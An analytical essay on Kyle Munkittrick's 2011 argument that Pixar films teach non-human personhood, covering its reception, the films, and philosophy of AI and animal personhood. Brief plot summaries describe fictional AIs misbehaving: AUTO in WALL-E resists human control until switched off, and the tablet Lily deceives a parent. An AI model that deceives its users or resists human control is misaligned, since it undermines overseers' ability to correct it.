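# Kyle Munkittrick's essay on non-human personhood in Pixar films

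## The essay, its author and its idea of a person

In *The Hidden Message in Pixar's Films* (2011), Kyle Munkittrick argues that a being need not be human to be a person, and that Pixar, the American animation studio behind *Toy Story*, *Finding Nemo* and *WALL-E*, has been teaching its audiences this idea. He expects the generation that grew up with the films to be readier to grant rights to intelligent animals, robots and enhanced humans if any of them appear.

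The essay appeared on 14 May 2011 on Science Not Fiction, a group blog on the website of *Discover*, an American popular-science magazine. It is partly a fan letter. Munkittrick opens by declaring his love for Pixar, embeds a seven-minute tribute reel by Leandro Copperfield, dares the reader not to be moved by it, and refuses to watch *Cars*. He also playfully borrows the language of conspiracy theories, writing of a "skeleton key" and a "subliminal concept", and calls the films "all but propaganda" for non-human personhood. But he says they will affect how we define the rights of millions or even billions in the coming century. Readers disagreed widely about how much of this he meant.

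Munkittrick makes three claims in this playful essay, and each needs a different kind of support. The first is that the films share a pattern, which anyone can check by watching them. The second is that non-humans with the characteristics of a person deserve a person's rights, which needs a moral argument. The third is that the films have already changed their viewers, or in his words that Pixar "has settled the personhood debate before it arrives". That claim is about what viewers think, so it can't be established by studying the films alone.

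### The author

In 2011 Munkittrick had recently completed a master's degree at New York University in critical theory and bioethics, the study of moral questions in medicine and biology. He kept a personal blog, Pop Bioethics, and was a program director at the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, which Michael Cook calls a transhumanist think tank in *Transhumanist sets goalposts for the future*. Transhumanism is the view that people should be free to use technology to go beyond present human limits. The institute described his degree and post when it reprinted *When Will We Be Transhuman?* (2011), another of his *Discover* pieces, that July.

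Discover's *Content by Kyle Munkittrick*, an index of his posts for the magazine, runs to seven pages, with titles such as "Aging Is Our Enemy; Death Is Our Ally" and "Exoskeletons Will Be the Eyeglasses of the 21st Century". Several of the posts, like the Pixar essay, examine a popular film or game for its view of enhancement. The most similar is a post of 5 August 2011 on *Rise of the Planet of the Apes*, a film in which an experimental drug makes a chimpanzee, Caesar, as clever as a human. In *Rise of the Apes*, Munkittrick (2011) calls it possibly his favourite pro-enhancement film, and argues that the real villains of the Frankenstein story are the horrified crowd and the scientist who abandons what he has made. He also separates whether scientists should attempt something at all from how they can do it ethically. On this reading, things go wrong for Caesar because humans make a mind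 and then fail to look after it.

The July article is the more useful companion to the Pixar essay because it sets out the programme he thinks the films belong to. *When Will We Be Transhuman?* grew out of a question that readers had put to the economist Tyler Cowen on the blog Marginal Revolution about what would have to happen for transhumanism to count as achieved. Munkittrick offers seven conditions, including artificial limbs that people prefer to their own, an average lifespan above 120 and a legal right to do as one likes with one's own body. The seventh, headed "Persons, not People", is that talk of rights will shift from common humanity to personhood. If forced to guess, he would say that meeting all seven will take about two centuries.

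Munkittrick's recent essays for 3 Quarks Daily, an online magazine of science, philosophy and the arts, include one on principles for human enhancement.

### What the words mean

The argument of the Pixar essay hangs on a few terms, some of which Munkittrick uses loosely.

*Human* is the name of a biological species, while *person*, as many philosophers and bioethicists use the word, means a being with the moral standing, and perhaps the rights, that we normally give to humans. In daily life the two words apply to the same individuals, so most people treat them as synonyms. Remy, the hero of *Ratatouille*, is biologically a rat, but he has ambitions, taste and friends, and Munkittrick counts him as a person. Gizmodo's *When does an animal count as a person?* describes a movement of scientists, philosophers, ethicists and lawyers who think that some living animals are also persons and should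 have legal protections like ours. One of the article's two experts, Lori Marino, taught neuroscience at Emory University and was science director of the Nonhuman Rights Project.

In the Pixar essay, Munkittrick writes that any non-human with the "characteristics of a person" should have a person's rights, but he doesn't list those characteristics. The claim is hard to dispute and settles little without such a list. In the July article, two months later, he names sentience, empathy, self-awareness, tool use, problem solving, social behaviour, language and abstract reasoning. He proposes that animals, including humans, should have rights in proportion to how far they possess these characteristics. He would regard the system as in place once African grey parrots, gorillas and dolphins had the same rights as a human toddler.

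A scale of this kind would also apply to humans. In the comments under the institute's reprint, a reader asked whether two people with different levels of empathy or reasoning would have different rights. A defender of the scheme said yes, above and below certain thresholds. He or she gave the example that an IQ of 120 and one of 130 would make no difference, but somebody at 65 would have different rights from somebody at 90. In the Pixar essay, by contrast, a character either is a person or is not, and the only problem is that others have failed to recognize those who are.

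People who reject the whole approach often appeal to *human exceptionalism*, the view that humans have a special moral worth simply because they are human. On that view, a newborn baby has a moral worth that a dolphin lacks, regardless of how well either can solve problems. Wesley J. Smith (2011), a senior fellow at the Discovery Institute's Center on Human Exceptionalism, attacked the July article on these grounds in August, without mentioning Pixar.

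*Sentience* causes the most confusion. Strictly, it means the capacity to feel, for instance to be in pain or to enjoy a meal, while intelligence is the capacity to learn and reason. An ordinary dog is sentient, though it can't follow an argument. In the Pixar essay, Munkittrick first observes that every film has a non-human character with "human levels of intelligence". A few lines later he says the films ask us to accept one idea, that "Non-humans are sentient beings", and he calls this the central difference between Pixar's universe and ours. In the strict sense, this doesn't distinguish Pixar's animals from real ones, since real dogs and rats can suffer. He must be using the word as science fiction does, where a "sentient" alien is one you could have a conversation with. He seems to have known the strict sense too, since his July list has separate entries for sentience and abstract reasoning.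 Which sense he means matters in practice, because if feeling is enough for moral standing, a very large number of animals already have that standing without being able to talk.

*Moral standing* is also different from *legal personhood*. A being has moral standing if it matters for its own sake, so that one can wrong it. Legal personhood is the capacity to hold rights or duties in law, and it does not require a mind. A company can own property, sign contracts and be sued, but people don't generally think that dissolving it is a kind of killing. Most people believe that cruelty wrongs a pet dog, but the law in most places treats the dog as property. Munkittrick writes only of "rights", but he expects the matter to move from fiction into "politics and policy", so he seems to have legal rights in mind as well.

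Lawyers had written about non-human personhood before Munkittrick. In March 2011 Brookings published *Endowed by Their Creator?*, in which the law professor James Boyle asks whether constitutional personhood could extend to beings such as Hal, an imaginary artificial intelligence. Boyle also takes examples from the laboratory. Irving Weissman, a stem-cell researcher at Stanford, was considering mice whose brains would consist entirely of human cells, and planned to kill any that showed a hint of humanness. In *Do Androids Dream?*, F. Patrick Hubbard (2011) proposes a test, of a kind companies have never had to pass, for a machine that asks to be treated as a person and not as property. Hubbard argues that the machine should have a legal right to personhood if it can interact with its surroundings and engage in complex thought and communication, has a sense of itself and cares about carrying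 out a plan for its life, and can live in a community with other persons on terms of at least mutual self-interest.

In its mild sense, *transhumanism* means the freedom to use technology to exceed present human limits. Allen Porter's *Bioethics and Transhumanism* (2017) gives the strong sense, a movement that wants to transform the human organism radically, with the final aim of becoming "posthuman". Munkittrick's example in the July article is a person who seriously considers swapping a healthy hand for a better, cybernetic one. In the Pixar essay, Munkittrick calls the superhero family of *The Incredibles* transhumans, although their powers are inborn rather than technological.

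*Uplift* is the same ambition applied to animals, using technology to raise their intelligence. The idea goes back at least to H. G. Wells's *The Island of Dr. Moreau* in 1896, according to Syfy, the American science-fiction channel, and Caesar the chimpanzee is a recent case. Munkittrick's Pixar example is Dug, the dog in *Up* whose collar turns his thoughts into speech. The example is slightly doubtful, because the collar may only translate what Dug was thinking anyway. Some people want uplift to happen, including the futurist George Dvorsky, who considers it a moral duty. Gizmodo wrote about an article of his in *Should we create animals with human-like intelligence?*, published the week the ape film opened.

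*Anthropomorphism* is the habit of giving human traits to animals or things, as when Disney made Robin Hood a fox in a hat. Many readers first asked whether Pixar is doing anything more than this.

### How the essay spread

Futurismic, a blog about science fiction and the future, covered the essay on 18 May, four days after publication. The blogger wrote that most people who find sinister agendas in the media are "loonies", but largely exempted Munkittrick, suspecting him of "agent provocateur and tongue-in-cheekness". The blogger also enjoyed how cross some of the commenters at *Discover* had become. Futurismic's own commenters were mostly unimpressed, and one pointed out that talking puppets go back to *Pinocchio* in 1883. On 20 May another blog, Subrealism, posted a long extract under the title *the hidden message in pixar films* (2011).

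By 22 May, political bloggers were discussing the essay. Roy Edroso (2011) labelled it "NERD ALERT", remarked that anyone who grew up with Bugs Bunny might be somewhat skeptical of it, and suggested that Republican candidates should demand to know what President Obama was doing about the coming robot menace. His main targets were two bloggers who had taken the essay more seriously. FuturePundit granted that the films might make people fond of robots but thought this was bad, since a machine intelligence could escape its ethical programming. The law professor Glenn Reynolds replied that movies are a poor source of moral guidance and invited readers to look at the people who make them.

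Two days later the essay reached Disney's fans through The Disney Blog. Its post *Pixar's Extropian Secret Plan for the Future* (extropians were an early school of transhumanists) introduced Munkittrick as a bioethicist, praised the essay and called the idea of equal treatment for all sentient beings "a lovely thought", but doubted whether anyone at Pixar had ever had such a plan in mind.

Three more notices are undated. *The hidden posthuman messages in Pixar movies*, published on the science-fiction site io9 and now on Gizmodo, presented the piece as a futurist's essay. It was sympathetic, and answered in advance the complaint that all cartoons have talking animals. *Pixar Films*, on the fan-culture site The Mary Sue, called the essay "amazing" and looked forward to a future of WALL-Es and Dugs. On LessWrong, a forum about rationality and the future of artificial intelligence, a member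 posted a series of extracts as *Pixar works to make the future better*, and wrote in a one-line introduction that Pixar "is promoting transhumanist ideals". That claim is much firmer than the original essay, in which the word "transhumans" appears once, for the Incredibles, and "transhumanism" never appears. Readers attached the label, perhaps because they knew Munkittrick's other writing.

A longer and less friendly reply, *Pixar's Class Problem* (2011), appeared on 9 July on a blog of essays about technology, psychoanalysis and the philosopher Slavoj Žižek. It described Munkittrick as so optimistic "as to border on pronoia", the suspicion that the world is plotting to do you good. In August 2014 a Christian blogger who liked most of Pixar's films quoted Munkittrick's essay at length as a reminder that storytellers can settle a culture's deepest debates without anyone quite noticing, but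 added that Munkittrick might be giving the studio too much credit.

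## The pattern the essay finds in the films

Munkittrick begins with Disney's *The Lion King* (1994), which Pixar didn't make. He says it is the only Disney film with no trace of human beings: no trash on the Serengeti, no planes overhead, no animals in hats. The only exception he finds is that Zazu, the king's hornbill, knows the song "I've Got a Lovely Bunch of Coconuts". In Disney's other films without magic, the animals either take the place of people, as in *Robin Hood*, or interact with humans who live in the wild, as in *The Jungle Book*. He uses *The Lion King* as a picture of a world without humans so he can ask what changes when Pixar puts them back.

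### Three rules and two human roles

Munkittrick finds three rules in Pixar's films. There is no magic to cause or solve problems. Humans exist in the world of the story, even if they are mostly in the background, as in *Finding Nemo*. At least one main character is intelligent but not human. The rule against magic has to be read loosely, since nobody explains why the toys in *Toy Story* are alive. He seems to mean that each film has one impossible premise and no magic beyond it.

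He next sorts the films by what the humans do in them. In the group he calls Human as Villain, the heroes are all non-human and the humans are either in the background or a threat, like Sid, the boy who tortures toys in *Toy Story*. In Human as Partner, a non-human hero befriends a human and they form a team. The eleven features Pixar had released by May 2011 divide as follows.

| Group | Films | Number |
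|---|---|---|
| Human as Villain | *Toy Story*, *A Bug's Life*, *Toy Story 2*, *Finding Nemo*, *Toy Story 3* | 5 |
| Human as Partner | *Monsters, Inc.*, *Ratatouille*, *WALL-E*, *Up* | 4 |
| Exception | *The Incredibles* | 1 |
| Excluded | *Cars* | 1 |

*Cars* takes place among talking vehicles, with no humans. Munkittrick leaves it out as "ridiculous and out of character for Pixar", which comes close to discarding a film because it breaks the rule. A reader of The Disney Blog asked whether the rules applied to the *Cars* movies. *The Incredibles* has no non-human hero, and its superpowers are hard to tell from magic. The other nine of the eleven films keep all three rules.

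His next generalization, that every Pixar team includes both a human and a non-human who is as intelligent as a human, is much less accurate and holds for only four films. It can't be true of the five Human as Villain films, because he has just defined them as films whose heroes are all non-human.

### The arc, and how well Ratatouille fits it

Munkittrick bases most of his argument on those four films because he finds in them a story about winning recognition. A non-human hero lives among his own kind but differs from them, and they cast him out. He meets and joins forces with a human who is also a misfit, and both communities object. Finally, an act of courage or decency wins over the doubters, and those who accepted the non-human receive a large reward.

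*Ratatouille* is the clearest case. Remy belongs to a colony of rats who live on garbage, and he wants to cook. His father uses Remy's keen sense of smell only to check the food for poison. Remy loses his family in a sewer and ends up at Gusteau's, a famous Paris restaurant, where the clumsy garbage boy, Linguini, has just ruined a soup. Remy repairs it and Linguini gets the credit. The head chef then orders Linguini to get rid of the rat. Linguini takes him to the river, complaining about his troubles, and notices that Remy is nodding in answer. Munkittrick loves this moment, when a human realizes that the rat is a thinking being. From then on they cook together, with Remy under Linguini's hat, steering him by pulling his hair.

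Both rats and humans object. Remy's father shows him a shop window full of dead rats as proof of what humans are like. When Linguini tells the kitchen staff that Remy has been doing the cooking, they walk out, and only Colette, the cook who trained Linguini, comes back. Remy's colony helps, and Remy serves ratatouille to the feared critic Anton Ego. The taste reminds Ego of his childhood. He asks to meet the chef, and after Remy shows him around the kitchen, Ego writes that the cook at Gusteau's is the finest in France.

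The ending of *Ratatouille* is more mixed than the essay's summary of it. Munkittrick mentions the risk that health inspectors will close the restaurant, and in the film they do. Ego loses his job and his reputation, but Remy ends up cooking at a small bistro where Ego is a contented regular. Ego's review doesn't mention that the chef is a rat, so the public never has to decide what it thinks of him. A few humans and rats come to accept one another, more or less in private.

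The other three films fit the pattern less well. WALL-E, the last working robot on an abandoned Earth, has nobody around to cast him out. Mike and Sulley, the heroes of *Monsters, Inc.*, go into exile only after they have met Boo, the human child. In *Up*, Dug's pack laughs at him before he joins the humans, but this is the only film for which Munkittrick names no reward. He also says that humanity gains enormously in every case, but when Mike and Sulley discover that laughter yields more energy than screams, the monsters benefit, because their city runs on that energy.

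*Monsters, Inc.* also reverses the problem of recognition. The monsters believe that a human child's touch is deadly, and Sulley has to learn that Boo is a person. This fits the general idea that one kind of being can fail to see persons in another, but Boo is a little girl, and the audience already knows she is a person.

### Three stages of a rights struggle

Munkittrick arranges the films as three stages in what he expects to be this century's main battle over rights. In the Human as Villain films, non-humans discover and develop their personhood, and we begin to suspect that animals and objects have inner lives. In the Human as Partner films, exceptional individuals on both sides recognize each other. *The Incredibles* comes last because its outsiders are enhanced humans. He argues that the society that once feared and banished the superheroes comes to accept them because of how they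 love and protect one another. He concludes that enhancement doesn't make anyone inhuman.

Munkittrick's stages do not follow the order in which Pixar released the films. *The Incredibles* came out in 2004, before three of the four partner films, and *Toy Story 3*, which belongs to his first stage, was the studio's newest film when he wrote. His example of personhood in development is Buzz Lightyear, who becomes "self-aware as a toy". But Buzz has a complete mind from his first scene, and he is disappointed to learn that he is a toy and not a space ranger. In *The Incredibles*, acceptance has limits even at the end, when Dash, the family's super-fast son, holds himself back to come second in a school race.

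### The characters he leaves out

The essay's most awkward omission is AUTO, the computer that steers the spaceship *Axiom* in *WALL-E*, one of the four films that matter most to the essay. AUTO talks, plans and gives orders, so it seems at least as intelligent as WALL-E himself. It is central to the account of the film in The New Atlantis, an American journal about technology and society. AUTO plots to keep the ship in space forever, and the humans get home only because the captain reaches the manual override in time and switches AUTO off.

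A defender could reply that AUTO merely carries out an old order never to return to Earth, whereas WALL-E and EVE, the probe he falls in love with, come to want things that nobody programmed them to want. The director, Andrew Stanton, described the essence of the film as "irrational love defeats life's programming". This would be a good reason to count WALL-E as a person and AUTO as a tool. But accepting it would mean abandoning the test of "human levels of intelligence" that Munkittrick applies elsewhere, and real humans would have to tell the two kinds of machine apart.

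Non-human villains are less of a problem. Lotso, the strawberry-scented bear in *Toy Story 3*, runs a day-care center like a prison and abandons the heroes to an incinerator. The enemies in *A Bug's Life* are grasshoppers. These characters make Human as Villain a poor name for the group, and Munkittrick partly admits this when he says the humans are really pieces of the environment. But they don't weaken the idea of a non-human person, because a toy that can hold a grudge for years has as good a claim to personhood as one that can love.

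### The films made since

Pixar has released twenty more features since the essay appeared, so we can test the pattern on films that Munkittrick couldn't have chosen to suit it. *Brave*, which came out only thirteen months later, breaks the rules because it has magic and its most important animal is really a human. A witch's spell turns a queen into a bear, and her daughter has to undo it. *Onward* (2020) breaks two rules, since its heroes are elves who use a wizard's staff in a world without humans.

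The story of two misfits has lasted better, and *Luca* (2021) follows it nearly step by step. Luca is a young sea monster who takes human form when he is dry. When his parents plan to send him to the deep sea to keep him away from the surface, he runs away to a fishing town where people hunt his kind. There he and Alberto, another young sea monster, team up with Giulia, a girl who is something of an outcast. When rain exposes the boys during a race, Giulia's father, a fisherman who had hated sea monsters, stands up for them, and the town accepts them. Luca gets to go to school, and Alberto gets a home. However, the director, Enrico Casarosa, called the sea monster a "metaphor for feeling different", which suggests his subject was human outsiders.

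*Elio* (2025) also has two misfits, a lonely orphan and Glordon, the gentle son of an alien warlord. But nobody doubts that the aliens are persons. They run a union of worlds, and the human boy has to prove himself worthy of joining it, which he tries to do by letting them think he is Earth's leader. The film could have raised the question of personhood with the copy of Elio that the aliens make to take his place at home. The copy sacrifices himself to distract the military while the real Elio rescues Glordon.

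*Hoppers* (2026) keeps all three rules and is the closest Pixar has come to a film about politics between species. Mabel, a student, transfers her mind into a robotic beaver to save a glade from the mayor's new road. She finds that the animals have monarchs and a council, and befriends George, the beaver who is king of the mammals. Her speech to the council goes wrong, and the animals decide to assassinate the mayor. A butterfly named Titus then takes control and plans a massacre. Humans and animals defeat him, the animals put out a wildfire that threatens the city, and the mayor moves the road. This is the large reward that Munkittrick would predict. The settlement is more familiar, since the glade becomes a wildlife preserve, which people already set up for animals they don't regard as persons.

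In *Toy Story 5*, released in June 2026, eight-year-old Bonnie gets an intelligent frog-themed tablet named Lilypad, or Lily, and begins to neglect everything else. *In the New Toy Story Movie, Toys Lose Their Jobs to AI* (Gioia, 2026), written in February from the trailer alone, predicted an anti-technology film and compared the toys to redundant Amazon workers. That prediction holds for much of the story. Lily thinks the toys are holding back Bonnie's social life, and tricks Bonnie's father into putting them in storage. But after other girls mock Bonnie online, Lily feels so guilty that she boards a donation truck to give herself away. The toys chase the truck and persuade her to help Bonnie make a real friend, and the toys and devices do this together.

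Lily, the tablet, ends up as a member of the team, with a conscience. She contrasts sharply with AUTO in *WALL-E*, which Stanton also directed. Her story supports the essay's basic idea better than anything in the first three *Toy Story* films. The one large reservation is that the toys accept her, and no human has to decide whether she is a person.

### Did Pixar mean it, and is it new?

The Disney Blog's writer had never heard a Pixar animator discuss anything like equal treatment for all sentient beings. He says that giving human qualities to animals and objects is a standard animation technique, and that the heroes are non-human because that serves the story. He takes the films' message to be that love can turn up anywhere. Munkittrick offers no evidence about the studio's intentions, though he writes as if Pixar had a purpose. The easiest reply is in Futurismic's summary of the essay,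 which says Pixar may be doing this "deliberately or not", since films can share a pattern that nobody planned. But without a plan, "propaganda" is the wrong word, and we need some other reason to pick out this pattern from the many that eleven films will share. One Futurismic commenter argued that by the same reasoning, Pixar was also teaching people that only males exist.

The other common complaint was that none of this is new. Besides Bugs Bunny, Edroso mentioned Kipling and Bulgakov, whose *Heart of a Dog* is about a surgeon who turns a stray dog into a man and regrets it. Futurismic's commenters added the sarcastic robot in the 1960s television series *Lost in Space*, as well as fairy tales, myths and legends.

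According to the io9 notice on Gizmodo, cartoons are full of talking animals, but in a film like *101 Dalmatians* we take the talking for granted because we see the story from the dogs' side, while Pixar's non-humans often have to work hard to persuade humans that they deserve something like human rights. This difference is real, and it describes *Ratatouille* very well. It doesn't describe the toys in *Toy Story*, who go limp whenever a person enters the room and put great effort into not being recognized. The theme also predates Pixar. Pinocchio spends his whole story trying to become a real boy. In Disney's *The Rescuers* (1977), which Munkittrick lists among the films where animals take the place of humans, two talking mice save a kidnapped girl, who talks to them as friends. That film satisfies all three of his rules and has a human on the team.

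### Other readings of the same films

The New Atlantis published its interpretation of *Up* and *WALL-E* before *Toy Story 3* came out, and therefore before Munkittrick's essay. It treats the two films as critiques of technology and consumerism that draw on the Book of Genesis. In *WALL-E*, humans have spent seven hundred years on a cruise, gliding on hoverchairs with screens in front of their faces, until the captain learns to want the Earth again and takes back control from his ship. The article links this to the French thinker Jacques Ellul, who feared that technology and the cult of efficiency had become a self-perpetuating system. Stanton denied setting out to make a message movie about the environment and said he was thinking about relationships.

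The two readings differ most sharply on *Up*. For Munkittrick, Carl, the boy Russell, Dug and the giant bird Kevin are a team of persons. In the New Atlantis reading, Carl's fault is that he refuses to be the master of the creatures in his care. He keeps telling Dug "I am not your master!", and he redeems himself by accepting the caretaker's dominion that God gives humans in Genesis. The film's ending supports this view, because Carl finally tells Dug that he is Dug's master, and Dug is overjoyed. Their relationship is affectionate and perhaps just, but not equal. The readings are easier to combine for *WALL-E*, because a love story between robots can show what is wrong with the humans only if we already accept the robots as characters who can love.

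Khazaal, Gorsevski and Linné (2026) assess recent animation much more harshly in *Media Analysis of Racism and Speciesism (MARS) test finds Oscars so AnthropoScenic*. Speciesism is bias or unequal treatment because of someone's species. The researchers took all 90 animated features and shorts nominated for Oscars from 2016 to 2024, narrowed them to 52, and asked up to fifteen yes-or-no questions about each, with every "yes" counting against the film. Five questions concern animals, five racialized human characters, and five the connections between racism and speciesism.

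Khazaal and colleagues judged that 83% of the films reinforced stereotypes of animals as pests, threats, food, cute companions and the like. In 69%, the animals had no goals of their own that suited their species, and 77% never challenged a ranking with white male humans at the top and animals at the bottom. But 44% gave their non-human characters some personal and emotional depth. The researchers acknowledge that these judgments depend a good deal on the viewer.

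Khazaal and colleagues' sample includes several later Pixar films but none of the eleven in the essay, which are too old. The percentages cover all the studios together, with no separate score for Pixar, so the comments on individual films are more useful here. In *Soul* (2020), a jazz pianist lands in the body of a therapy cat, and Khazaal and colleagues object that the cat's own point of view disappears. In *Turning Red* (2022), a red panda stands for a girl's emotions. They read *Luca* almost as the reverse of a story about acceptance, since the boys win their place by behaving as humans and by showing fishermen where to find more fish. They praise *Kitbull*, a Pixar short in which a kitten and a pit bull have desires and feelings that suit their species. They also note that *Incredibles 2* (2018), the sequel to the film Munkittrick places at the top of his three stages, treats a raccoon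 as a pest, which the superhero baby hits, burns and blasts with lasers.

The test's criteria are nearly the opposite of the essay's. Remy would do badly on the question about whether an animal's goals suit its species, because he wants to run a kitchen in Paris. That ambition is a large part of why Munkittrick counts him as a person.

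## From likeness to rights

Suppose the films do show what Munkittrick thinks they show. It still doesn't follow that a real non-human should have rights, and he spends only a few sentences on that step, most of them about *The Incredibles*. Put in order, they make this argument:

1. What we value in human beings is their character and their bonds with one another, not their species or their strength.
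2. Beings that are not human could have character and bonds of the same kind.
3. Whoever shows the characteristics of a person deserves the rights of a person.
4. So if such beings appear, they will deserve those rights.

The first premise goes further than its evidence. Munkittrick writes that the traits we value have nothing to do with physical powers, and the superhero family illustrates this well. But the family is human, so the example doesn't show that species is irrelevant too. He also says that the way you treat others "determines how human you really are". Taken literally, this would make cruel people less than persons, but we give even murderers lawyers and trials. He probably means that personhood depends on the capacity for character and attachment, which cruel people also have.

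In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, the philosophers Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015) argue that some possible AIs deserve moral consideration similar to what humans deserve. Their first premise is that if one being deserves more moral consideration than another, some relevant difference between them must explain why. Their second is that there could be AIs that differ from humans in no relevant way. The AIs they have in mind reason as humans do and can also feel joy and suffering, so a machine that is merely clever wouldn't qualify. The argument doesn't rely on a list of valued traits, so it works equally well for readers who care most about reason and those who care most about pain.

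It also depends on species being irrelevant, and they give the support for this that Munkittrick's first premise lacks. They imagine a society in which some people have artificial brains that work just like natural ones, and neither they nor their friends know it. If the truth came out, it would be cruel to start treating those people as lesser beings. In another case, the owner of a robot with a fully human-like mind decides to stop paying ten dollars a month for its upkeep so that he can buy a magazine subscription, and tells the robot that it should be grateful for the life it has had. They compare the owner to parents who painlessly kill their nine-year-old because they would rather have a boat. They conclude that we would probably owe more to such a being than to human strangers because we made it, which is much the same reason Munkittrick blames Frankenstein.

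Their conclusion is narrower than Munkittrick's, though, because it covers only beings who match us in every way that matters. The case for giving rights to Dug, whose mind is still very much a dog's, would need a separate argument.

### What a film can simply tell us

Munkittrick writes of non-humans that "display" the characteristics of a person. In a film, a character that displays these characteristics can be taken to have them. Remy narrates his own story, and we see how the toys behave when they are alone. The audience doesn't need to wonder whether Remy has an inner life, because the filmmakers have decided that he does. In real life, we have to infer an inner life from behavior, which can mislead us.

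Pixar's animators are extremely good at producing the behavior. In *Sweet Motion*, an essay for the film magazine Reverse Shot, Nelson describes *Luxo Jr.*, the studio's short film about two desk lamps. The smaller lamp shudders with anticipation before it jumps on a ball. When the ball deflates, the lamp moves its shade up and down twice, first in disbelief and then sadly. The lamps have no faces and say nothing, yet we become attached to them in under two minutes.

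Schwitzgebel and Garza call this danger the ASIMO Problem, after a four-foot Honda robot that Schwitzgebel saw dancing and kicking soccer balls at Disneyland. By the end of the show he would have been very reluctant to shoot it, though he assumed it was no more conscious than a laptop. If ASIMO and a stranger both fell off a boat, a passenger who believed the robot's cries might save it and let the stranger drown. People could also make the opposite mistake and feel no sympathy for a boxy machine with real feelings. Schwitzgebel and Garza therefore advise engineers to build machines that provoke the reactions they deserve, and to avoid building any whose moral status is unclear.

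They credit good science fiction with teaching that it doesn't matter what a mind is made of, and complain that weaker science fiction relies on cuteness. Pixar does some of both. We accept Remy because of what he thinks and cares about, but his large eyes and his walking upright to keep his paws clean also help.

### WALL-E as a test case

In *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, Ward (2025) proposes three conditions that a machine must meet to be a person, but allows that they may not be enough. The first is agency. A system has agency to the extent that we can usefully describe it as having beliefs and goals, and to the extent that it adapts its behavior to pursue coherent goals in many settings. WALL-E easily meets this condition. He follows EVE from a garbage heap into space and through a ship he has never seen, and steers himself with a fire extinguisher when he ends up outside it.

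The second condition is theory of mind, the ability to think about what others think and want, and the ability to use it to communicate in language. WALL-E saves a plant for EVE because he knows she wants it. His ability to use language is harder to establish, since he can say little beyond his name and hers. But he has learned from an old musical that people in love hold hands, and he holds out his hand to EVE, wanting her to understand. The philosopher Paul Grice, whom Ward cites, thought that to mean something is to want your audience to recognize that you want a response from them, and WALL-E's gesture fits that description. He fails, as real animals do, if the condition requires sophisticated language.

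Self-awareness, the third condition, has four parts. Two are knowing facts about oneself and knowing that they apply to oneself, and WALL-E shows both when he repairs himself with parts from dead robots of his own model. Another is introspection, learning about one's own states from the inside, which is hard to show in a film. The last is self-reflection, judging one's own aims and changing them, for which EVE is the better candidate. She arrives caring only about her order to find a plant, sees a recording of WALL-E looking after her while she was dormant, and later throws the plant aside to look for parts that could save him.

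Ward also asks what makes an AI the same individual over time. Near the end of the film, EVE rebuilds WALL-E, but he wakes up as an ordinary trash compactor who doesn't know her. His body works perfectly, yet the audience fears he is gone. Copies and retrained versions of a language model raise the same question.

Ward found the evidence about the language models of the time, such as GPT-4, inconclusive. They showed many signs of agency and sometimes beat humans on tests of theory of mind, but the results depended heavily on how the tester worded the prompt. They scored better than chance but worse than people when tested on facts about themselves. There was some evidence of introspection, but Ward knew of no test for self-reflection.

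Researchers have since studied introspection more closely. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports experiments that planted the internal pattern for a concept in a running model and tested whether the model noticed anything. The experiments found a limited, functional kind of awareness, strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) summarizes later work by Lederman and Mahowald, who found that models could often tell that something was odd but made up what it was. Neither result is about self-reflection, the ability closest to Munkittrick's idea of character.

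WALL-E is also an easy case because he both feels and acts on moral reasons. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) reports near consensus that such a being is a person, and says the dispute is over beings that do only one of the two. In *Artificial Persons* (2026), Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think that feeling isn't necessary. On the account they take from the political philosopher John Rawls, a person needs a sense of justice and a conception of a good life. They argue that a machine without feelings could have both, though they don't believe any current system does. They also doubt that artificial persons should get the same rights as us, because such beings would differ from us in what they need to survive and why they cooperate. If they are right, the third premise is too simple, since "the rights of a person" would not mean one fixed set.

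### Persons by agreement

In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) don't want a test for personhood, and they name Ward's work as an example of the approach they are avoiding. They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies assign for practical reasons and can separate. Societies have assigned some of these to ships and a river without anyone having to believe they were conscious. Under maritime law, a court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay for the harm it has done when the owners are out of reach. In 2017 New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person, in recognition of the local Māori people's relationship with it as an ancestor.

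A viewer who took this approach to *Ratatouille* would ask whether Remy can own his bistro, sign a lease or be held responsible for a case of food poisoning, rather than whether he is really a person. Those questions are useful, and the film skips them. But Munkittrick most wants the doubters to be wrong about Remy even before they change their minds, and this approach can't support that. If the community's agreement makes someone a person, the cooks who walk out have overlooked nothing. Leibo and colleagues could make only the much milder complaint that a different arrangement would work better.

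### Others made familiar

Munkittrick says approvingly that the films make strange beings "so clearly akin to us". The blog post *Pixar's Class Problem* calls this domestication. The monsters of *Monsters, Inc.* turn out to be ordinary people with jobs, and the toys Sid assembled from mismatched parts look horrifying but are kind. Horror films do the reverse and make a doll's smiling, human face frightening. Drawing on the psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan, the post argues that no one can fully understand another mind, and that people who love others only as mirror images of themselves will hate whatever stays different.

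This is a good objection to the films as moral training but a weaker one to the argument, because the third premise gives a sufficient condition for deserving rights, not a necessary one. An alien with no friendships might deserve consideration because it can suffer, but viewers would have to get that idea from somewhere other than the films. No Pixar hero poses the kind of problem that Schwitzgebel and Garza describe. They imagine a mind that splits into a million people the day before an election and merges again the day after, and they expect it to baffle our ordinary moral sense.

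The blogger also asks which humans these characters resemble, and accurately notes that Sid's mother feeds him Pop-Tarts, his house is full of trash and his father lies passed out beside a pile of beer cans, while the house where the toys live is spotless. The blogger sees the same snobbery in *WALL-E*, where the humans are fat, wasteful Walmart shoppers and the robot has a collector's taste. That reading is less convincing, since the passengers are all that we see of humanity and the ship's computer is the villain. The charge of snobbery also fails for the other partner films, whose villains are the head of a company, a head chef and a famous explorer with his own airship. Still, the audience of *Toy Story* can learn to love a cowboy doll while also learning to look down on the neighbors.

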